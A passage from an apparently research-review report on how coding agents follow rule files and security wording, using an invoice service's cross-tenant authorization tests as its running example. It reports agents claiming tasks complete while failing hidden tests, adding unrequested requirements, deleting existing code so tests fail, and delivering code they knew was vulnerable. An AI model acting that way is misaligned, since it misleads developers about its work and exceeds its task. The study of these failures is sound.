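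No published experiment appears to have compared channels for delivering a rule about two-tenant tests. The closest is a pilot in *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), which tested what happens when two channels conflict. The researchers wrote four pairs of incompatible style rules, put the two rules of a pair in different channels, and then swapped them in a fresh session. Across nine models and 916 runs, system prompts, project rule files and user instructions tied for the best average rank, 2.22, ahead of tool descriptions at 3.78 and skill descriptions at 4.56. The tie is an average across models, and only six of the nine produced this exact ordering individually.

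The pilot offers little reason to move the invoice service's rule into the system prompt in the hope that it will override a task that reads "just add the endpoint, skip the tests". It offers some reason to keep the rule out of a skill if other instructions are likely to contradict it. But the pilot tested style rules, and it measured which of two conflicting rules the agent followed. Usually nothing contradicts an instruction to write a Birch test, so the agent only has to remember it and do the extra work.

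Huang and colleagues also report how often agents followed rules in each place during their main set of coding tasks, including 79.1% of the time for project files and 73.6% for system prompts. These figures can't settle the choice either, because the team put different rules in each place, and those in project files may have been easier to follow.

*SCOPE* (2025) tested, outside coding, whether guidelines added to an agent's prompt work better in the system prompt or the user prompt. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, the agent answered 46.06% correctly with all the guidelines in the system prompt, 41.21% with all of them in the user prompt, and 32.73% without the method. The agent made fewer errors while working when the guidelines were in the user prompt (1,000, against 1,461 with the system prompt). The researchers suspect that it followed the guidelines too strictly in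 the user prompt and stopped exploring early. Such strictness might be useful for authorization tests, but accuracy on GAIA gives no direct evidence of that.

The choice is therefore mostly practical. The standing rule belongs in the root rule file, and the expected results for an endpoint in its task specification. Even a rule that loads correctly may have no effect. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that compliance with such files was common but uneven.

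### What developers write in rule files now

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 rule files for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot from 1,925 public repositories. Of the files whose content the researchers classified, 75.9% covered test procedures and 14.8% covered security. Test procedures can be as simple as the command that runs the suite, so the share of files that tell an agent which cases to test may be lower. The researchers searched only root directories, so they would have missed security rules in nested or path-scoped files.

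Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, examined an older rule-file format for the code editor Cursor. They gathered 12,110 files and labeled each passage by topic, by hand, in a random sample of 65. Of those 65 files, 14 were in Cursor's newer format. Security accounted for 4.2% of the labels, and testing and error handling together for 6.0%. For access control, the paper gives both 1.0% and 1.9%. These are shares of passages, so they can't be compared with the 14.8% of files in the larger study.

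Sun and colleagues quote an access-control instruction that reads "Validate user permissions before any operation". It gives no policy and requires no test, so an agent could treat adding `@login_required` as compliance. The testing instructions they describe ask for unit tests, end-to-end tests and high coverage of critical paths, but the Acme test alone gives the faulty invoice handler full line coverage. Their sample is small, and most repositories with these files had a single maintainer, so commercial multi-tenant projects may well have better rules.

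Sun and colleagues found that 67.3% of the Cursor files never changed after they were created, whereas Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found frequent small edits in the repositories they studied, all of which had at least five GitHub stars. Those edits mostly added text and seldom removed any, so even a frequently edited file can contain outdated lines.

### When the rule file is out of date

Xu and Wu tested what agents do when a rule file conflicts with the existing code. They built 40 small Python projects in which the rule file asked for one convention and the code consistently used another, for example `print` in the file and `logging` in the code. The projects covered 16 kinds of convention, each in both directions, so a model's own preference could not explain the result. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each had to add a feature that involved four or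 five of these choices.

The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of 720 choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs but followed the file in most of its choices. Codex mentioned it in only 2 of 80. In 20 runs, Codex also rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

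In another 160 runs, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's personal rule file. The sentence told the agent to follow the existing code's conventions when documentation and code disagreed, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%. Neither agent rewrote existing code, and the tests passed in every run.

Xu and Wu attribute the original behavior to the channel, since the file arrives as an instruction and the code as tool output. Their experiment is consistent with that explanation but doesn't rule out another. The file also contained a direct command, while the code only showed what earlier programmers had done, and an agent might follow an explicit command over an example wherever the command appeared. Distinguishing the two explanations would require delivering the same command as tool output.

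The invoice rule can go out of date in this way because it names a fixture, `birch_client`. If the team renames the fixture to `other_tenant_client`, an agent may create a duplicate under the old name, or change the name back and break other tests. A reviewer would probably notice either change.

An outdated role could do more harm. Suppose that, under the rule, the agent logs in all three users as `member`, but the company has since restricted deletion to a new role, `billing`. Birch's attempt to delete Acme's invoice now fails because of the role, so the denial test passes even if the tenant check is missing. The positive control exposes the mistake, because the owner can't delete the invoice either. But item 9 of the rule requires the agent to correct the application when a test fails. An agent that trusts the rule might let members delete invoices again, which would make the suite pass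 but reverse the company's decision.

Xu and Wu's sentence is risky here as written. If none of the existing handlers compares tenants, then leaving out the comparison is the convention of the existing code. Their paper suggests a way around this by distinguishing rules, such as "run the tests before you commit", from descriptions of the code, which the agent can check. The name of a fixture is a description. Who may delete an invoice is a rule, and the code should not overrule it. A narrower sentence could keep them apart:

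```markdown
If this file names a fixture, role or path that no longer exists, use
the current equivalent and report the difference. If the code allows
something that docs/access-matrix.md denies, correct the code.
```

Xu and Wu did not test this version, and it would not help with `member`, a role that still exists but has lost a permission. For that case, the team can leave the role's name out of the rule file and set the users' role once in the test setup, which it is more likely to update when roles change.

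## Whether agents follow instructions about testing

Even when the invoice rule is in the model's context, the agent can ignore it. A developer can also wrongly credit the rule for tests that the agent would have written anyway. Studies of agents' ordinary work give a rough idea of how much testing to expect without a special instruction.

### How often agents' changes include tests

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents in public Java and Python projects. Of the 4,387 that changed application code, 50.4% changed no tests.

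Even when a pull request includes tests, they may not run the new code. Dipongkor and colleagues took merged pull requests in projects that they could build and ran the test suite with and without the agent's test changes. The agent's tests caused more of the newly added lines to run in 23 of 64 Java pull requests (35.9%) and 136 of 605 Python ones (22.5%). Among the pull requests without a gain, the existing tests already ran every new line in 42.2% of the Java ones but only 8% of the Python ones. Most of the Python pull requests without a gain (74.8%) contained new tests that exercised other code.

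Human developers leave out tests too. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) analyzed 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. They found traces of a coding agent in 18,375 and treated the rest as human work, although some developers may have used an agent that left no trace. Test code changed in 60.1% of the agent-supported pull requests and 59.4% of the human ones. These figures include pull requests that changed only tests. Excluding those, 44% of agent-supported and 45% of human pull requests changed no test code, as calculated from the published percentages.

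The agent-supported pull requests came mostly from projects that test less, which lowers their overall figure. Milanese and colleagues therefore compared pull requests of the same size within the same project, and found a larger difference than this near-tie. At 50 changed lines, their model predicts test changes in 56.4% of agent-supported pull requests and 43.8% of human ones. The odds of a test change (the chance of one divided by the chance of none) are 1.65 times as high for the agent-supported pull requests. The difference varied greatly between projects, and in 114 of the 391 projects the agent-supported pull requests changed tests less often than the human ones.

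Agents also added new tests more often than humans did and updated existing ones less often. Among pull requests that changed both application code and tests, 43.3% of the agent-supported ones added a test that calls the changed code, compared with about 34.5% of the human ones. In the same group, 21.7% of the agent-supported ones and 26.4% of the human ones modified an existing test of that kind. Following the invoice rule mostly means adding new tests, which agents do relatively often. They may be less reliable at keeping those tests up to date. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three coding agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the updated behavior. The Birch deletion test would become such a test after the change to the `billing` role described earlier.

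Neither study separated projects whose rule files ask for tests from projects with no such rule, so their figures describe agents' work under whatever instructions developers had given. An agent with no instructions might test less.

### Why tests often miss the refusal

Applications often refuse a request by raising an exception, which stops the handler and makes the web framework send an error response. The invoice handler can do this by comparing the tenants explicitly:

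```python
invoice = Invoice.query.filter_by(id=invoice_id).first_or_404()
if invoice.tenant_id != current_user.tenant_id:
    raise NotFound()
return jsonify(id=invoice.id, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The Acme test runs the `if` line, but only a cross-tenant test such as Birch's reaches the `raise` line. A refusal written this way is error-handling code, which agents' pull requests often leave untested. Dipongkor and colleagues sorted the lines that agents had added by type and counted those that neither existing nor new tests ran.

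| Type of added line | Java: share that no test ran | Python: share that no test ran |
|---|---|---|
| `if` | 13.3% of 308 | 62.5% of 3,094 |
| `return` | 39.8% of 367 | 71.4% of 2,189 |
| `throw` (Java) or `raise` (Python) | 67.5% of 80 | 82.3% of 536 |
| Inside a block that handles exceptions | 86.0% of 43 | 81.0% of 1,356 |

The Java column shows the same pattern as the Acme test. The tests ran almost seven-eighths of the `if` lines but only a third of the `throw` lines, so they often evaluated a condition without triggering the error. The sample is small, however, with only 80 `throw` lines and 43 lines in exception-handling blocks.

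Most of the Python figures are higher, but they are harder to interpret. The tests did not run 58.4% of the added `import` lines, which normally run as soon as a file is loaded. Much of the new Python code was therefore probably in files that no test loaded, so its `raise` lines went untested along with the rest.

The counts cover all kinds of errors, such as malformed input and failed connections, and the researchers did not identify which lines were authorization checks. The counts would also miss many authorization faults, because neither the faulty handler nor the version that checks the tenant in the database query has a `raise` line to count. The figures suggest that agents seldom test refusals unless directed to, but can't show how often agents leave authorization checks untested.

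### How often commits matched the rule file

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied whether agents' work matches the instructions in real rule files. They collected 621 versions of rule files from public repositories, together with 6,541 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in 268 of those repositories. A commit is one saved set of changes, and a pull request may contain several. The researchers proceeded in three steps:

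1. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions. The team kept the 6,552 that the model judged to be explicit, to describe a concrete action, and to leave a visible result in the project's files. "Run the linter" fails the last condition, because the files do not show whether the agent ran it.
2. For each remaining instruction, another model wrote ten scripts that could check a commit for compliance. It also wrote ten pairs of invented commits, each with one that complied and one that didn't. The team accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script largely agreed with it. This produced a script for 4,123 instructions.
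3. The team ran each script on the commits that an agent had made while that version of the rule file was in force, skipping commits that touched no file of a relevant type. At least one commit was available for 2,053 instructions, and the team made 18,594 checks in total.

An instruction's compliance rate is the share of its relevant commits that passed the check.

| Kind of instruction | Instructions checked | Mean compliance | Median compliance |
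|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,053 | 59.8% | 100% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Security | 18 | 58.6% | 98.7% |

Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and only 8.3% in some, so the mean of 59.8% does not describe a typical instruction.

Agents complied less often with testing instructions than with instructions about implementation details, such as naming conventions. Voria and colleagues still found this difference when they included only instructions with at least three or at least five relevant commits. The effect is small, though. In a randomly chosen pair with one instruction of each kind, the chance that the implementation instruction has the higher compliance rate is 15 percentage points greater than the chance that the testing instruction does. The 18 security instructions are too few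 to support a conclusion.

Copilot's mean compliance was 66.0%, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Each agent worked in different repositories under different rule files, so these figures are not directly comparable.

Many of the rates are based on very few commits. The median instruction had three, and 540 instructions had only one, so their rates could only be 0% or 100%. This explains part of the split between "always" and "never", but probably not most of it. Among the 819 instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme, compared with 91.7% in the full sample.

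The scripts are a larger source of error. One of the researchers read a sample of 94 accepted scripts and found that 67 (71.3%) correctly checked what the instruction asked for. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the rule file as a requirement. If the invoice rule gave `test_birch_cannot_read_acme_invoice` as an example, such a script would reject a good Birch test with a different name, making compliance look too low. Scripts could also be too lenient. When a commit contained nothing relevant to the instruction, 62.3% of the accepted scripts reported compliance. The team excluded such commits by file type, but any it missed would make compliance look too high. The researchers could not determine which error was larger overall.

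Checking each commit separately may also understate how often agents follow testing instructions. The median commit changed only one file. An agent that commits the invoice handler and then the Birch test has followed the rule, but a script that looks for both in the same commit would record a violation. This problem doesn't affect naming conventions, so it might account for some of the gap between the two kinds of instruction.

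The study also had no comparison group without the instructions. An agent that uses pytest because every existing test uses it would count as following an instruction to use pytest. The 49.2% is therefore an estimate of how often commits matched testing instructions and doesn't measure how often an instruction changed what the agent did.

### What changes when agents get a rule file

To measure a rule file's effect, researchers have to give agents the same tasks with and without it. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* with four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. They used 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written rule files, and 300 from SWE-bench, an established collection of real bug reports from popular projects. The SWE-bench projects had no rule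 files, so the researchers had the agents generate them. They also tested generated files on the 138 tasks.

The rule files did not reliably help agents complete tasks. Developers' own files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five if the files had no effect. Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench and by 2% on the other tasks, and these differences could also be due to chance. Generated files raised costs by 20% to 23%, and developers' files raised them by up to 19%.

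With a rule file of either kind, agents ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used more of the tools that the files named. When a file mentioned uv, a program that manages Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. That gap may partly reflect that developers mention uv in projects that already depend on it. The increase in test runs is stronger evidence because it comes from comparing the same tasks with and without a file. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents generally followed the instructions and that a failure to follow them does not explain the lack of improvement.

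An agent in this study could therefore test more without succeeding more often, because success meant passing a set of tests that the experimenters had chosen. The agent's own tests did not count. If the task were to add the invoice page, an agent that wrote all 16 tests from the access matrix would score the same as an agent that wrote none, provided both handlers passed the experimenters' tests. The missing tenant check would affect the score only if one of those tests logged in as Birch. The researchers counted how often agents ran tests but did not report what new tests the agents wrote, and they name security as a subject for future work.

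Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested agents on 17 tasks from three Python projects under three conditions: no project guidance, the whole rule file in the prompt, or a project wiki whose pages the agent could open when needed. For two of the three projects, the wiki contained far more text than the rule file. Codex attempted all 17 tasks and Claude Code attempted 15, with three runs per task under each condition. Hidden tests determined whether each of the 288 evaluated runs succeeded.

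| Agent | No guidance | Rule file in the prompt | Wiki pages on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

These differences are small, but the experiment could have missed a substantial effect. In Khatri's simulations, a study of this size would detect a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time. A study would need roughly 120 to 200 tasks to detect a 10-point difference reliably.

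The rule file for opshin, a compiler and one of the three projects, warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code started the full suite 3.67 times per run on average without guidance, 2.44 times with the rule file, and 1.67 times with the wiki page, which contained the same text for this project. This comparison covers only four tasks, and the differences may be due to chance. Gloaguen and colleagues found an increase in test runs instead, but the two results are compatible if agents mostly follow the instructions in the particular file they are given. If a developer puts both this kind of warning and the invoice rule in one file, the file should also include a quick command for the authorization tests, or the agent may write them without running them.

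Khatri also looked at the runs that had failed only a few hidden tests, to see whether missing information had caused the failures. In one task, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it instead wrote code that retried failed requests. In another, it built a whole compiler optimization but made a subtle mistake. A typical rule file would not have prevented such errors, since they came from how the agent designed or wrote the code.

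The missing tenant check is a different kind of failure, because the condition is easy to add but depends on a policy that may not be evident from the code. Khatri leaves open whether a file would help if it contained a fact the agent could not work out. The weak results for general guidance are therefore poor evidence of what effect the access matrix would have.

### What the averages suggest for the invoice rule

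Some features of the invoice rule should help agents follow it. It specifies particular tests in plain commands and names the fixtures to use, much as the rule files in the controlled study named tools. Its results are also visible in a commit. Voria and colleagues recommend writing one concrete behavior per rule and avoiding phrases such as "when appropriate", and most of the rule's nine items come close to this.

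The main reason for doubt is the amount of work. An agent can follow an instruction to use uv by typing a different command. To follow the invoice rule, it may have to create a second tenant with its own users and records, then write up to 16 tests for the basic operations on one type of record. It could easily do only part of this, such as testing the anonymous caller and Birch's attempt to read the invoice but not updates or deletions. The compliance study can't show how common partial work is, because its scripts only marked each commit as compliant or not. A lenient script might only check that the name `birch_client` appears in the test files, so a single test would be enough.

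An average for single instructions is also a poor guide to how often agents follow a rule whose parts depend on one another. A test of a refused deletion is most useful if the agent gives the callers the same role, tests the cell for Birch, reads the invoice again afterwards, and adds the positive control. If the agent did each of these 49.2% of the time, the mean for testing instructions, and the four were independent, it would do all of them only about 6% of the time (0.492⁴ ≈ 0.059). If it always did either all four or none, the figure would be 49.2%. The true figure for the invoice rule could lie outside this range, because its instructions may be easier or harder to follow than the average one.

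A developer can learn more by watching whether the agent follows this particular rule. Agents followed most instructions either always or never, so the first few endpoints are likely to be informative. If the agent adds three endpoints without any Birch tests, it will probably leave them out of the fourth too, and the developer should reword the rule or enforce it another way. Good compliance with the project's naming conventions is not a reason to expect Birch tests.

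An agent's own report is weak evidence that it has done the work. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Codex worked through 36 steps of coding tasks under a rule file, and the tests it cited passed every time. In 11 of those steps, it reported the task complete although its code passed fewer than half of the experimenters' hidden tests, which checked what the task had asked for. In one step, Codex had added its own requirement that callers send an extra identifier with each request of a certain type. Its 17 tests passed, but two of the three hidden tests failed. An agent could likewise require an extra identifier for the invoice page and send it in both the Acme and Birch tests. Both tests could pass even though Acme's existing software, which doesn't send the identifier, could no longer open an invoice.

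### No direct trial found

A direct trial would give agents the same programming tasks with and without an instruction to write cross-principal or denial tests, then examine the tests and the application code. A single query of one archive for preprints since September 2025 found no such trial, but one may exist elsewhere or use different terms.

The closest match was *SecProbe* (2026), which evaluates how coding agents deal with security vulnerabilities. In one case, the agent was instructed to serve files from a vault only to registered callers, and to check authorization separately from path containment (whether a requested file name stays inside the permitted folder). The agent's code confined requests to the right folder but did not check the caller, so the experimenters could bypass the authorization rule by requesting `hello.txt` as a caller named `public-guest`.

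The agent had the authorization rule in its task specification and still left out the check, so stating the policy is not always enough. A single case can't show how often this happens. The task did not ask for tests, and the experimenters made the forbidden request themselves. If the agent had written that request as a denial test and run it, the test would have failed and given the agent a reason to correct the code, but *SecProbe* did not try this.

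## Whether security wording in the prompt changes the code

A developer might try to replace the long nine-item invoice rule with a few words in the task. These could be a general reminder ("make it secure"), a quality cue ("make it ready for production") or a named requirement ("return an invoice only to users of the tenant that issued it"). Only the named requirement specifies which users may read which invoices. The general reminder mentions security but no particular fault, and the quality cue doesn't mention security.

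Several experiments have compared the code that models write with and without security wording in the prompt. They measured the application code, and the prompts did not ask for cross-principal tests. The results therefore help show whether the wording alone might fix the invoice handler, but provide little evidence about whether the agent would also write the Birch test.

### General reminders

A typical security reminder to a coding agent is "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities" (*Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, 2025). Estimates of the effect of such a reminder differ widely.

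Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, found that security wording had almost no effect. They gave five models 50 programming requests, such as writing a C function that reads a list of integers into memory, and then repeated the requests with a system prompt about security. Their own analyzer, which can prove some faults mathematically, found vulnerabilities in 64.8% of the programs without the system prompt and 60.8% with it. That is 10 fewer vulnerable programs out of 250, and the whole reduction came from GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

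However, the prompt was not purely general. It combined all three kinds of wording by asking for best practices, protection against integer overflow (a calculation whose result is too large for the space reserved for it) and production-ready code. Results for the memory-allocation programs hardly changed, even though missing overflow checks were their typical fault. When Blain and Noiseux later returned 89 programs with proven faults to the models that had written them and asked for a security review, the models identified 70 as vulnerable.

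*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), a newer benchmark, found a much larger effect. It gave four models 450 tasks with and without one added sentence asking for a secure implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities. For three of the four, the sentence raised the share of solutions that both worked and were secure by 15 to 21 percentage points. The share that worked barely changed, and most solutions were still insecure.

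The type of model may explain some of the difference. Andročec (2026) notes in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* that in *BaxBench* (2025), a benchmark of complete web back ends, a general security reminder helped only reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Blain and Noiseux used older models, including GPT-4o, which has no such step. The two studies also set different tasks and counted different faults, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

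Neither result transfers easily to the invoice handler. Blain and Noiseux had no category for authorization, since their "authentication" requests concerned passwords and session tokens. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, information exposure and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the server send a request to a destination it should refuse, stayed near the bottom of the results even with the reminder. The paper concludes that a reminder doesn't make the agent consider which data to withhold. The invoice handler's fault is that it returns data it should withhold.

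Duarte and colleagues offer a reason to expect this. An injection fault, in which a program runs a user's input as part of a command, has one definition for a given language and its libraries, so a model can learn the fix once and apply it in any project. The rule for Acme's invoices is specific to one product, and a model can't learn it from the instruction "make it secure".

### "Ready for production"

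Deng and colleagues tested quality cues on tasks taken from real applications, starting from their audit of 200 deployed applications. Two agents, each with two sets of security instructions, examined every application and produced 11,150 reports, which the team merged into 2,125 candidate vulnerabilities. Another agent discarded those it found no way to exploit. Two researchers then checked the remaining 1,287 against the source code and the live sites, and confirmed 1,186. They found at least one in 182 of the applications (91%). Broken access control accounted for 339 of the confirmed vulnerabilities, 261 of them in server code, where the faulty invoice handler would be.

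The researchers next selected 70 of these vulnerabilities and restored each project to its state before the fault appeared. They asked an agent for the same feature again and checked by hand whether the fault came back. The baseline was a short, non-expert prompt to GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model. Seven variations each changed one thing, and the researchers ran every task three times under each configuration. No prompt revealed the fault they were looking for.

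The table gives the number of runs in which the fault returned. "Hidden security rules" are requirements that the user never stated, such as a server-side permission check. "Insecure instructions" are faults that the project's own text specified. In one application from the audit, CLAUDE.md contained instructions for the agent to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed amount, and to store the result in the public code.

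| Configuration | All faults | Hidden security rules | Insecure instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 of 210 (25.7%) | 16 of 66 (24.2%) | 1 of 12 (8.3%) |
| "Ready for production" | 23 of 210 (11.0%) | 4 of 66 (6.1%) | 3 of 12 (25.0%) |
| Security-hardening skill | 25 of 210 (11.9%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) | 0 of 12 |
| "Write well-structured code" | 48 of 210 (22.9%) | 16 of 66 (24.2%) | 5 of 12 (41.7%) |
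| "Review your changes" | 50 of 210 (23.8%) | 16 of 66 (24.2%) | 3 of 12 (25.0%) |
| Stronger model | 55 of 210 (26.2%) | 16 of 66 (24.2%) | 4 of 12 (33.3%) |
| Weaker model | 83 of 210 (39.5%) | 27 of 66 (40.9%) | 8 of 12 (66.7%) |
| Detailed technical prompt | 96 of 210 (45.7%) | 24 of 66 (36.4%) | 7 of 12 (58.3%) |

A request for production-ready code reduced failures on hidden security rules by three-quarters, even though it mentioned none of the rules. This suggests the model often had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it when the request was casual. The other two cues had no effect on these failures, so a developer can't assume that every phrase about quality will work.

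Deng and colleagues report that the same cue raised the rate for insecure instructions from 8.3% to 25.0%. This column covers only four faults, though, and the increase is from one run to three. Six of the seven variations had at least three failures, so the baseline's single failure may have been luck. The column is too small to show that the cue does harm, but it gives no sign that the cue makes an agent overrule an unsafe instruction. If a task specification said that any logged-in user may open an invoice, adding "ready for production" would probably not change the outcome.

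The detailed technical prompt did worst. From the agents' traces, Deng and colleagues concluded that detailed instructions made the agent follow the request more literally and use less of its own judgment about security. For the invoice service, such a prompt might read: "Add GET /invoices/<id>. Require a login, look the invoice up by its number, return its number and amount as JSON, and return 404 if it doesn't exist." An agent that follows this exactly produces the faulty handler. The study's prompts deliberately omitted the security criterion, so its results aren't evidence against detailed specifications that include the authorization rule. They do suggest that a specification with every detail except that rule may be worse than a casual request.

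In 90 of the 434 runs in which a fault returned, the agent acknowledged the risk but still delivered the vulnerable code, often with a warning or a comment. A comment such as "restrict this to the invoice's owner" does not stop a release, but a failing Birch test can. Three identical runs gave mixed results for 123 of the 560 combinations of fault and configuration, so one correct invoice handler is weak evidence that a cue works.

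The team grouped these results by cause rather than by type of vulnerability, so it is unclear what share of the hidden-rule failures involved a missing ownership check. The experiment also scored each run only on whether the original fault returned, so any new fault an agent introduced would not have affected the score.

### Named requirements

Dhuri (2026), in *Specification Before Generation*, tested a fixed 267-word text that he calls a specification frame. It describes a regulated financial and healthcare code base and gives concrete rules: store money as decimals or whole cents, give every timestamp a time zone, and keep passwords only as slow, salted hashes. Five models from different companies each answered 50 programming tasks, once with the frame before the task and once without it. Dhuri used nine automated checks for particular defects and counted only the checks relevant to each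 task.

With the frame, defects fell from 148 to 23 across the 250 pairs of answers. The average reduction ranged from 0.16 defects per task for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Bandit, a security scanner developed independently of the study, reported 53 issues of medium or high severity without the frame and 11 with it.

Dhuri observes that the frame helped most where a model's own habits were weakest. This is partly because models that made fewer mistakes had fewer to remove. GPT-5.6 Sol made only 12 of these mistakes in 50 tasks without the frame, so its average could not have fallen by more than 0.24 per task. The frame removed between 67% and 93% of each model's original defects, and the model that started with the most defects did not have the largest share removed.

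For the invoice service, the most important detail is what the nine checks looked for:

- floating-point numbers used for money, and exact comparisons between them
- timestamps without a time zone
- database queries assembled from strings
- redirects to an address that the user supplied
- file paths that could leave the intended folder
- passwords or keys written into the code
- weakly protected passwords
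- requests that take effect twice if the caller repeats them

None of the nine would detect a missing ownership check or flag the faulty invoice handler. In the study's 14 tasks on authentication and access, defects fell from 19 to 8, but these were defects such as weak password storage and unsafe redirects. This was also the smallest proportional reduction of any subject area.

The trial has other gaps. Dhuri wrote both the frame and the checks, although Bandit's results agree with those of his checks. He did not test whether the programs worked or try an equally long text without rules, so some of the effect could come from the extra text prompting the models to deliberate more. The content may still matter. Two tasks emphasized time zones in their own wording, and no model made a time-zone mistake on either, with or without the frame. If authorization behaves similarly, a requirement in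 the task specification might work as well as one in a standing file, but two tasks are little evidence for this.

Andročec tested wording closer to the invoice rule, because it included an ownership requirement. Claude Code and Codex each built 100 web applications twice, once without and once with a paragraph of security requirements in the prompt. One requirement told the agent to let users "act only on their own resources". Scanners reported about a third fewer findings per application with the paragraph, and the reduction was similar for both agents.

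This figure can't show whether the ownership sentence had any effect. Andročec ran the scanners in their default configurations, which contain no access matrix for the application under test. One scanner, Semgrep, found none of the 30 access-control vulnerabilities in Duarte and colleagues' benchmark. An application that didn't follow the ownership sentence at all could still get a better report because it now had secure cookies.

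The paragraph also roughly doubled the number of outside packages that the applications declared. Reports of serious known vulnerabilities in those packages rose, while serious findings in the agents' own code fell by nearly half. Because every specification received the same paragraph, including one for a page that greets visitors by name, agents often added login and session features to applications that had no user accounts. A team that puts the invoice rule in a shared file for all its repositories could see similar additions in tools that hold no customer data. The trigger in the sample rule is meant to prevent this by limiting the rule to code that handles customers' records.

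A third approach is to select requirements for each task. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, used a program that reads the task and returns relevant requirements from a security manual that Farinha also wrote. The program had no access to the tests. On 59 short Python tasks, with a language model as the judge, the number of solutions that passed every security test rose from 26 to 46.

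Farinha then used 28 back ends from *BaxBench*, which runs functional tests and real attacks against each program. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the back ends under three conditions.

| Prompt | Worked | Worked and resisted every attack | Share of working programs that resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security wording | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Requirements selected for the task | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Prompt naming the weaknesses under test | 27 | 23 | 85% |

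The number of programs that both worked and resisted every attack rose only from 17 to 18 with the selected requirements, despite the increase from 65% to 86%. Fewer working programs were insecure, but fewer programs worked at all. The prompt that named the tested weaknesses produced more programs that met both conditions, although a developer would rarely know in advance which weaknesses a model will leave. Farinha generated each program once, and the differences in how many met both conditions could be due to chance.

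### When an agent applies a rule too widely

Strict wording can break programs that would otherwise work. In Farinha's experiment, six back ends passed their functional tests when the prompt omitted the requirements but failed when it included them. Four of the six new versions were stricter than the task required. One required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used `pass1`. Another would not start with the 11-character secret that the benchmark provided. A security engineer might prefer both decisions, but the programs no longer worked with their callers.

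Dhuri's later trial with coding agents, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, contains a clearer example. He adapted the frame into a 278-word rule file and put it in small web-application projects on payments, insurance claims, scheduling and access control. The agents worked on each project in three steps. For comparison, they also worked with no file and with a neutral file of similar length. Claude Code completed 20 projects under each condition. For the other agents, 12 projects were common to the conditions with and without the rules.

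The file had no measurable security benefit because the agents' code had no confirmed defects in any condition. The automated checks flagged 31 places across all conditions, and Dhuri, who reviewed each one without knowing its condition, judged them all to be false alarms. The checks looked for the same kinds of defect as in his first trial, so this result also doesn't show whether ownership checks were missing.

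The hidden tests gave these average pass rates at the final step:

| Agent | No file | Rule file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

One line of the file caused Codex's drop. It required any handler that a caller might retry to be idempotent, meaning that a repeated request takes effect only once, and to demand an identifier from the caller for this purpose. The line gave webhooks and payment calls as examples, but Codex also applied it to other routes, including one that issues access keys. This added the extra identifier that made hidden tests fail while Codex's own tests passed.

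Codex's interpretation had some basis in the prompt. Another line told the agent to choose "the strictest reading consistent with the task" when a requirement was ambiguous, while a third told it to implement exactly what each task asked. Dhuri had not noticed that these instructions could conflict, and his hidden tests follow his own interpretation. The other three agents gave priority to the task. Codex lost points in 6 of its 12 projects, but each combination ran only once and an error in the first step carried over into later ones, so the trial can't show how often this would recur.

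Authorization rules can lead to the same mistake, because their purpose is to make the application refuse requests. Suppose Acme emails each invoice to a customer with a link for paying without an account. The access matrix denies anonymous callers, because whoever wrote it was thinking of the page Acme's staff use. An agent asked to change the payment page could add a login requirement and a test that expects a 401 for an anonymous caller. The whole suite would pass, but Acme's customers could no longer pay.

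The positive control might not expose this error, because here the matrix leaves out a legitimate caller. A test that predates the rule and opens the payment link without a login would fail, provided the agent doesn't edit it. This is a good reason to keep the line "All existing tests pass without edits" in the task specification.

The wording can also limit how an agent complies and say what to do when two instructions conflict:

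```markdown
To follow this rule, check the caller whom the application has already
identified. Do not add headers or parameters that callers must send.
If the task or an existing test admits a caller whom the matrix denies,
leave that access as it is and report the conflict under "Policy needed".
```

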